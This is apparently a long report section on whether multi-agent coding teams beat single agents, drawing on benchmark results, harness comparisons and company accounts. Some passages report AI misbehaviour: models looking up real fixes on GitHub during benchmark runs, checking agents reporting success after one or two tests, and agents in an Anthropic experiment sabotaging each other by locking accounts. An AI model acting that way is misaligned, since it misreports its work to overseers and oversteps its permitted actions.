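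The closest equivalent on SWE-bench is the iCAT-AGENT experiment, which ran the same team with two base models on each of Verified and Pro. On both benchmarks, the model that scored higher alone gained less than half as much from the team as the other model did. But the models come from different companies, and two per benchmark are too few to establish a trend. Lyu and colleagues ran whole-program tests on successive OpenAI models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the team's gain on hard tasks fell, but its median gain on randomly chosen tasks rose.

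### Using a team only where one agent fails

Gao and colleagues suggest combining single agents and teams. In **routing**, a model rates each task's difficulty and sends only the harder tasks to a team. In a **cascade**, a single agent tries every task, and a team takes over only if the answer fails a check.

Routing scored 2% higher than the team on a mix of GSM8K and AIME problems, at half the cost. Those problems are easy to sort by difficulty. When asked to choose directly, the rating model sent all 60 AIME problems to the team but only 53 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. On SWE-bench, a short issue can describe a difficult bug, so an agent might have to search the repository before it can judge how hard the task is.

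If the single agent's answer passes the check on a share $p$ of the tasks, the cascade costs on average

$$C_{\text{single}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{team}}$$

per task. On DS-1000, the cascade scored 71.2%, compared with 62.9% for the single agent and 62.3% for the team, and used 56% of the team's tokens. But the check was the benchmark's own grader. The 71.2% is therefore an oracle score, the share of problems that either system solved, and a second run of the single agent might have raised it as well.

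With a reliable check, a cascade would make teams much cheaper for strong models. In the earlier example, the team costs twice as much as a single agent and fixes half of its failures. When the single agent resolved 97% of issues at \$0.04 per issue, each extra solved issue cost \$2.67. With a cascade, it would cost \$0.16, whatever the single agent's score. In practice, developers have to rely on tests that agents write, and a wrong patch that passes those tests would never reach the team.

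### How far the model alone moves the score

Running many models in one harness shows most clearly how much the base model contributes. Vals AI lists 88 results on SWE-bench Verified, nearly all from mini-SWE-agent, ranging from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. Much of that range is the gap between small and large models, so comparing successive releases from one company better shows what a developer gains by upgrading.

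| Anthropic model | Resolved | Cost per issue | OpenAI model | Resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 | GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | $1.22 | GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | $2.42 | GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | $1.92 | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 |

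Each step in the table adds between 2 and 14 points, and the smallest steps could be due to chance. Costs rose and fell with no clear trend. The models improved most on the harder issues. On the 42 issues that reviewers expected to take an engineer one to four hours, Opus 4.5 resolved 40% and Opus 5 resolved 90%, while on issues expected to take under 15 minutes the score rose from 88% to 98%. Newer models may have memorized more of the answers during training, so the table probably overstates how much better they are at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

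A repaired version of SWE-bench Pro reduces the problem of faulty tasks, but not that of memorization. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers, helped by several AI audits, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. Agents could reach only the model during a run, and each patch was graded in a clean copy of the repository. Five models in mini-SWE-agent scored between 87.2% and 97.5%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, they scored between 52.9% and 88.2%, but those tasks were chosen partly because models had failed them, which widens the gap.

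### Keeping the model and changing the harness

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode, unlike mini-SWE-agent, have separate tools for reading and editing files and automatically shorten the conversation when it grows too long.

Liu and Han left out eight Verified tasks that need a network connection and divided the other 492 into a set of 45 issues that reviewers expected to take over an hour and a set of the remaining 447. They also repeated many runs unchanged to see whether a new harness alters the results more than a second attempt does. The table shows scores on the larger set for the four models that ran on it, averaged where a setup ran twice. The Opus row covers the 391 issues that all three harnesses completed.

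| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hard issues, rerunning the same setup changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

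The repeated runs show how easily noise can look like the effect of a better design. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Many of the gains that developers attribute to teams of agents are about this large and come from a single run.

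The harness did affect scores for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others on the larger set, probably because, unlike Claude Code, it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. OpenCode lost 33 issues in runs that ended this way. Raising the limit on the affected issues increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard issues, resolving 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent resolved 21 and 20.

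Costs differed much more than scores between harnesses, but only for some models. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard issues, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each issue resolved with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code's slightly higher score could be due to chance.

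Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But sending fewer tokens per call doesn't always reduce the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps per issue there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

Liu and Han also compared harnesses at an equal budget by counting any finished run as a failure if it had written more than about 7,900 tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three had tied at about 83%, but under this cap Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, because the harnesses write different amounts. A low cap on steps or tokens could distort a comparison between a team and a single agent in the same way. Liu and Han applied their cap after the runs had finished, and an agent that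 knew its budget in advance might work differently.

Liu and Han gave agents internet access in their early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. The Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded the early runs, but the same problem could affect any team test that allows internet access. Agyn's agents had GitHub access during their evaluation, which makes their score harder to trust.

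Dan and colleagues got similar results with three other models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran each in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another coding tool. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. They also estimated that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, with most of the rest due to differences between individual runs. The model's share would be larger if the models differed more in ability.

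### Where the harness has mattered

In 2024, the harness mattered a great deal. *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes that SWE-agent was more capable with an interface designed for a language model than with an ordinary command line. But by July 2025, the SWE-bench team's agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified using only a command line.

Liu and Han's tests with Claude Opus 5 suggest why special editing tools now matter less. Opus 5 resolved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard issues in standard Claude Code. Without the file-editing tools, it resolved 36 and 37 in two runs, because it could edit files through the command line instead. Without the command line, it resolved 34. It also resolved 34 in a year-old release of Claude Code, at 44% of the cost. The differences in issues resolved are all within the normal variation between runs.

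A harness can still compensate for a limitation in the model or its setup. *Identical Runs, Different Results* summarizes an experiment by Lewis (2026) that changed only how the harness managed the conversation history when the model could read very little text at once. The model resolved 72 of 169 issues instead of 43, a gain of 17 percentage points, and three other models also improved. Agents that can read a million tokens face this problem much less often.

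The rise in Epoch AI's scores after its February 2026 upgrade is harder to interpret, because the harness, test environments and token limits all changed together. The new harness is still a simple loop, with a command line and two editing tools. Epoch AI doesn't give the size of the increase. It also doesn't test the changes separately, so the gain may have come more from the extra compute allowed by the new token limits than from the tools.

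Public comparisons of coding tools often have a similar problem, because they change the model and the harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* ranks combinations of model and harness on an index of three benchmarks, with three attempts per task. Claude Code scores 58 points and Codex 53, but Claude Code ran Claude Fable 5.2 and Codex ran GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex leads OpenCode by 53 to 40 partly because OpenCode ran GLM-5.3. An earlier edition of the index, *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, suits this question better because it ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode.

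Vals AI's results also include a few models in more than one harness. GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of Verified in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The runs in Codex and Claude Code took about a quarter of the time of those in mini-SWE-agent and cost a third to a half as much, so the models may have been thinking less. The gaps in scores could reflect the amount of compute as much as the quality of the tools.

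Larger effects appear on other kinds of work:

- **Writing tests that reproduce a bug.** In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 48% of tasks in a version of OpenHands and 18% in a version of SWE-agent, which also cost four times as much.
- **Everyday digital work.** In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code.
- **Building an agent.** On one task in *AgentSWE* (2026), building an agent that translates scientific PDFs, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex and 42.8 in OpenCode.
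- **Long chains of requests.** In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled 20 requests in a row on the same repository. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 29 points fewer chains in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 did equally well in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

Bug fixing may depend less on the harness because the model only needs to search, edit and run code, which any command line allows. Everyday digital work also requires the model to put its findings into a usable document or file, and harnesses differ more in how well they support that.

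Weaker models also seem more sensitive to the harness. Inkling and GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest gaps between harnesses in their experiments, and turning off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before answering cut its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in Claude Code or OpenCode. Model strength doesn't fully explain the differences, because the best harness for one weak model can be the worst for another. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's logs lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness.

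Sometimes a harness scores low because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Developers who build a multi-agent team usually write a new harness for it, so better adapters, longer time limits or fewer cut-off responses could produce a gain that appears to come from teamwork.

### Whether stronger models delegate better

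A better model might make teams more useful, since a lead agent has to divide the work sensibly, write clear instructions and judge the results. *The Harness Effect* (2026), which tested six models on business tasks, gives the most direct evidence. Subagents worked reliably only with the two strongest models, which scored 0.86 and 0.85 on delegation, while the fastest and cheapest models scored 0.42 to 0.45. Models with higher baseline scores also gained more from the harness as a whole (a correlation of 0.99). But that gain is an average over eight capabilities, only one of which is delegation, and six models is a small sample.

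Some software experiments had similar results. On solar, GPT-5.6 Sol's team fell far behind a single agent, but Lyu and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 team scored 91.5%, compared with 81.3% for a single Opus agent. The Opus team cost \$167 and the single agent \$102. In Anthropic's experiments, newer models were also better at pooling facts and merging each other's code.

However, strong models often delegate when they don't need to. *MS-Eval* (2026) tests whether models use subagents sensibly in office-style work with many tools. GPT-5.6 Sol had an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. Its team and Claude Sonnet 5's team both did worse than a single agent on performance, efficiency and cost. Only Kimi K3 improved on all three, solving 11 more tasks with subagents than without them.

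On the accounting tasks of *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, about five per task. It still scored 0.8 points lower in the harness that offered them. Grok 4.5, the only model with a significant gain, delegated less often.

These results are compatible if a strong model runs a team well but is poor at deciding when to use one. On SWE-bench, where most issues need only a few changed lines, a lead agent that routinely delegates mostly adds computation. For the same reason, the results from business and accounting tasks may be weak evidence about bug fixing.

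The lead agent's ability also seems to matter more than its subagents' ability. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a small lead model that could reason before acting scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on the GAIA benchmark with subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. This supports using a strong lead agent with cheaper subagents. *Delegent* (2026) applies the idea to coding by letting a frontier model hand work to a much cheaper one, and reports lower costs without a loss of performance. Its baseline includes Claude Code's built-in subagents, so it compares two ways of delegating rather than a team with a single agent.

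### The three effects side by side

The table compares the effects of changing the model, the harness and the number of agents. Only the rows marked "Verified" share a benchmark, and they use different subsets of its issues. *Agents' Last Exam*, a broader benchmark whose results Liu and Han cite, is useful here because it varied both the model and the harness.

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on score, in points | Effect on cost | Source |
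|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model:** Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Verified | +8.4 | 0.7 times | Vals AI |
| **Model:** Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | Verified | +20.6 | 1.2 times | Vals AI |
| **Model:** GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Verified | +27.2 | 4.3 times | Vals AI |
| **Model:** best and worst of 12 | Agents' Last Exam | 16.8 apart | not given | Liu and Han |
| **Harness:** best and worst of 5 | Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 apart | not given | Liu and Han |
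| **Harness:** mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code, average of four models | Verified, easier issues | +0.2 | depends on model | Liu and Han |
| **Harness:** best and worst of 3 | Pro V2 | 0.9 to 7.5 apart | up to 2 times the tokens | Dan and colleagues |
| **Harness:** better history management, very short context | Verified, 169 issues | +17 | not given | Lewis |
| **Agents:** iCAT-AGENT against mini-SWE-agent | Verified | +3.6 and +8.4 | 1.1 and 1.4 times | Chen, Ahmad and colleagues |
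| **Agents:** four team layouts, average of nine models | Verified, 20 issues | −7.8 to −1.1 | 1.3 to 4.8 times the tokens | Kim and colleagues |
| **Agents:** Codex with subagents | ProgramBench, 30 programs | +1.2 to +4.7 | 2.6 to 3.2 times | Lyu and colleagues |

Upgrading the base model by one release typically raises scores about as much as a good team of agents does, and upgrading by several releases raises them far more. The largest harness gain in the table comes from a setup that few developers would now use. iCAT-AGENT's gains also include the effect of its code-analysis tools.

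For a developer with an older or smaller model, upgrading it is usually the best choice. GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone in mini-SWE-agent, resolved 93.0% of Verified at \$0.04 per issue, while iCAT-AGENT's team of GPT-5-mini agents resolved 64.6% at \$0.07. Memorized answers probably explain some of that gap, but it is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. A developer who already uses the strongest available model has to look for gains in the harness, extra attempts or a team.

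## Company reports from large agent teams

Several companies have published accounts of agent teams that built software far larger than a SWE-bench fix, including a compiler, a web browser and a database. These accounts show what large teams can produce and where they fail. But the companies rarely gave the same project to a single agent, so it is hard to tell how much using a team helped.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

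In February 2026, Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions.

The team had no lead agent, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project. To claim a task, it saved a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version control system that stored the code, forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A script then started a new session with an empty history. Carlini also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

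The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as programs such as SQLite and Redis, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

At first the work was easy to divide, because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with Claude's compiler,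 which gave each agent different bugs to fix.

The same sixteen agents were no better than one until a human found a way to split the problem. Carlini says that most of the effort went into the tests and the environment, so the compiler isn't solely the agents' achievement.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and stricter automatic testing reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The compiler still calls GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with every optimization on, its output runs less efficiently than GCC's output with none. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang. Lattner called the Claude compiler a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

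Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler could not compile any large real program. So the base model made a big difference here too.

Carlini did not run a single agent in the same loop, so it is unknown whether the team produced a better compiler for the money. The team probably saved a lot of time, since one agent running the 2,000 sessions in sequence would have needed up to 32 weeks. A lone agent would have avoided the merge conflicts and the duplicated kernel fixes, and each of its sessions would still have started with an empty history.

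### Cursor's browser and database

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used far more agents. Its first large project, in January 2026, was a web browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on the project at the same time and wrote over a million lines of code, using trillions of tokens. That is hundreds of times as many tokens as the C compiler took, for about ten times as many lines. Lin (2026) says in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser proved the concept but "fell far short of polished software."

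Lin, the Cursor engineer behind both projects, then rebuilt the system, which Cursor calls a swarm. Planner agents split a goal into parts, split those parts again where necessary, and delegate the pieces, which worker agents carry out. The shape of the resulting tree depends on the task, whereas Agyn has a fixed list of jobs (manager, researcher, engineer and reviewer).

Lin suspects that the tree helps mainly because each agent has less to keep track of, and that this matters more than working in parallel. A single agent on a long project has to track both the overall goal and the details, and it tends to lose one or the other. A planner never writes code, so details don't fill its history, and a worker can use its whole history for one narrow piece. If Lin is right, a single agent that regularly starts over with an empty history might get part of the benefit, as the single agents with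 cleared conversations did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

Large swarms also need different tools. Git locks shared files while it records a change, which is fine for one developer but slows down hundreds of agents. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits (recorded changes) per hour. Cursor wrote its own version control system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits per second. Conflicts between agents first show up there because every change passes through it, and Cursor built some of its coordination rules into the system. These rules have to deal with problems such as what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners working without information about each other build the same concept in different ways.

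According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor also tested a "field guide," a folder of notes that the agents maintain themselves. It has a fixed maximum length, and every new agent reads it at the start.

To measure the improvement, Cursor had the old and new swarms rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from its 835-page manual. The old swarm had struggled with this task before. The agents had no internet access and could not see SQLite's source code, its tests or a working copy of the program. They also did not know about sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, which Cursor then used to grade the results.

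The old and new swarms ran on the same models for the same length of time, with four combinations of models:

| Planners | Workers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 |

After four hours, the new swarm had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests across the four combinations, beating the old swarm in each. The old swarm's weakest run scored 11%. With Grok 4.5, the new swarm reached 80%, while the old one went out of control and Cursor had to pause it before it had run for two hours.

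This is a better experiment than the compiler or the browser because only the coordination changed. It is good evidence that how a large team is organized can determine whether it works at all. The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere, because Cursor chose a task on which the old swarm was known to do badly and had spent months improving the new one.

Cursor's experiment doesn't show that a swarm beats a single agent, because it didn't include a single-agent run. The Decoder lists the first two combinations as "solo" runs, meaning that one model filled every role, but more than one agent did the work. Lyu and colleagues found that single agents outperformed teams at low budgets on similar tasks, and Cursor's comparison doesn't test whether that also holds for a database.

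The scores don't show that AI successfully rewrote SQLite, although *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside analysis, notes that readers were divided and that quite a few believed it had. A database that gives wrong answers to 15% of test queries is not usable, and tests of query results don't check other things users depend on, such as speed or crash recovery.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

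Cursor's main commercial claim is about cost. Lin reports that every combination of models produced similar quality but that costs "varied enormously," which favors an expensive planner with cheap workers. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, another outside summary, explains that only a few parts of a large project, such as dividing up the work and making design decisions, need the best model, and the rest is following instructions.

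The claim is plausible but conflicts with some of the controlled evidence. When Samway and colleagues gave the programming to a cheaper model, their team of agents scored lower than a single agent running the stronger model. The results might differ because of the models (Composer 2.5 could be closer to the frontier than GPT-5.6 Luna) or because of Cursor's more detailed planning. "Similar quality" is also a loose description of scores that range from 73% to 85%.

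Mixing models makes a swarm cheaper than one that uses a frontier model throughout, but even the cheapest swarm may cost more than a single agent. A developer choosing between a swarm and a single agent needs to compare those two costs.

### The argument over lost context

Practitioners were already arguing about agent teams before these projects. In June 2025, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" by co-founder Walden Yan. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan's first principle is to share full agent traces, meaning everything an agent has seen and done, instead of single messages. A subagent that receives only a description of its subtask has no record of the decisions behind it and may misread the task.

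Yan's second principle is that every action involves unstated decisions about style, code patterns and special cases, and that these can clash when several agents write at once. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. In its example of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one agent might build the background and another the bird, and each could make sensible choices that don't fit together.

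All Hands AI's post "Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems" makes a similar argument about lost context. The company's OpenHands agent gives that argument some support, as it came within two issues of Agyn's four-agent team on SWE-bench Verified. But All Hands AI is willing to use extra compute, and it trained its own critic model to choose among repeated attempts.

Anthropic seemed to take the opposite side a day after Yan's post, when it described the multi-agent system behind Claude's research feature. According to *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a forum discussion that quotes both posts, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. The 90.2% is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points, and the team was free to use more tokens than the single agent.

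The same post is the source of the widely repeated figure that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Anthropic also found that single agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, so a team used roughly 15/4, or 3.75, times as many as one agent. This ratio is imprecise because people probably give teams harder questions, but it is close to the cost ratios of 2.6 to 3.8 in the controlled tests of Codex subagents.

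Anthropic did not recommend teams for every task, writing that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) used this point to reconcile the two posts, arguing that agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write. Two subagents that look up the same fact waste some tokens, but two that write the same function differently leave a program that someone has to repair.

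### How the positions changed in 2026

Cognition revised its view in April 2026. Yan wrote that "a narrower class works," in which extra agents contribute intelligence while the writing stays single-threaded, meaning that one agent makes all the changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes three designs that Cognition had tried:

- **A reviewer with no history.** A second agent reads the finished change without seeing the conversation that produced it. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. The coding agent then decides which reports to act on, since it knows what the user asked for.
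- **A "smart friend."** A cheap model does the work and asks a stronger one for help when it gets stuck. This disappointed Cognition when its own SWE-1.5 was the cheap model, because SWE-1.5 did not know when to ask or what to ask. Pairing Claude with GPT gave real gains on difficult work.
- **A manager.** One Devin splits a large task, starts other Devins on the parts and combines their results.

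The review figures are hard to compare with benchmark results. They don't show how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own change, or how many reports were false alarms. Verdent's review subagent added only about half a point on SWE-bench Verified. The Devin and Verdent results could both be right, because a better patch doesn't always raise a benchmark score.

The manager design also fits poorly with the rule about single-threaded writing, since several Devins write code at the same time. The rule now seems to be one writer for each separate piece of work. Cognition still rejects swarms in which agents negotiate freely, calling them "mostly a distraction." In November 2026 it extended the manager design with Devin Bots, which direct teams of Devins for days or weeks, as Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*.

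Anthropic has become more cautious about teams in its advice to customers. Its guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes companies that spent months on elaborate teams, only to find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. Teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, and they often take longer overall. The guide recommends them in three situations: when irrelevant material would fill an agent's history, when parts of a task can run in parallel, and when an agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions.

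In the guide, Anthropic particularly criticizes the role-based teams that many SWE-bench developers have built. In one of its experiments, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. Anthropic gives no scores for the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the published tests of role-based teams, but the test that rebuilt iCAT-AGENT's roles in Claude Code also found little benefit.

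Anthropic and Cognition disagree about whether it helps a reviewer not to know how the code came about. Anthropic counts this as a drawback, whereas Cognition thinks it makes the reviewer sharper, because its history is short and it has to work backward from the code. They differ less in practice, because Anthropic also recommends a separate agent for checking finished work, as long as that agent can judge the result by running it. Anthropic warns in its guide that such agents often run one or two tests and report success. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, stopped too early on ProgramBench in the same way.

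Separate checking agents may also become unnecessary. Anthropic says that stronger lead models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their subagents' work themselves. It also says that automatic summaries let a single agent work for longer before its history becomes a problem. Anthropic's April follow-up, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), describes five kinds of team and advises developers to start with the simplest that could work.

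### A company test with a baseline

Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, which includes the fantasy-game experiment, also describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The study is one of the few company reports that compare a team with separate agents. In one setup, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each finding. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

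| | Independent agents | Team of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per flaw | 310,000 | 102,000 |
| Flaws in the projects' core code | 21 | about 130 |
| Tokens per flaw in core code | 310,000 | about 200,000 |

Anthropic considers the team and the independent agents comparable on the core code, where the independent agents had been told to look. The team's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency therefore came mostly from being free to search elsewhere, which the independent agents could also have been allowed to do. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so running both would have found more than either alone.

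Searching for flaws also suits a team unusually well, because a flaw that one agent misses does not affect another's work. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depended on each other. In another experiment, it told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work, in some cases by locking the others' accounts. A lead agent that assigned the work sensibly would avoid this conflict, but companies that run many agents on shared systems may not always have a lead agent.

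### What the companies sell

All of these companies earn money from the products they describe. Anthropic charges for tokens, so it earns more from a team that uses 3 to 10 times as many. Its advice to start with one agent is more credible because it goes against that interest. The C compiler report is closer to advertising, since Anthropic published it alongside the new Opus 4.6, though Carlini lists the compiler's faults in detail.

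Cognition has argued for what it was selling at the time. In 2025 it sold Devin as a single agent and argued against teams. By the time Yan revised that view, the company was already selling managed teams of Devins and had announced that it would start charging for Devin Review, the reviewer whose results Yan cited. Models had also improved a lot in those ten months, so the change of mind may well be sincere. Cognition also has a commercial interest in mixing models. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, told Shao that one of its advantages is not being tied to a single lab's models, and Cognition trains cheaper models of its own.

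Cursor has a similar interest in cheap workers because it makes Composer 2.5, the worker model in two of the four SQLite combinations. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company in August 2026, a month after Lin's post.

Two customer figures also lack a baseline that would separate the effect of a team from that of a single capable agent. Cognition says that use of Devin Bots among its early customers grew tenfold in two weeks, which shows that customers find the product worth trying. Citigroup's chief executive credits a 30% cut in spending on technology vendors to bringing work in-house with Devin's help, but those savings came while Citigroup was using the existing Devin product.
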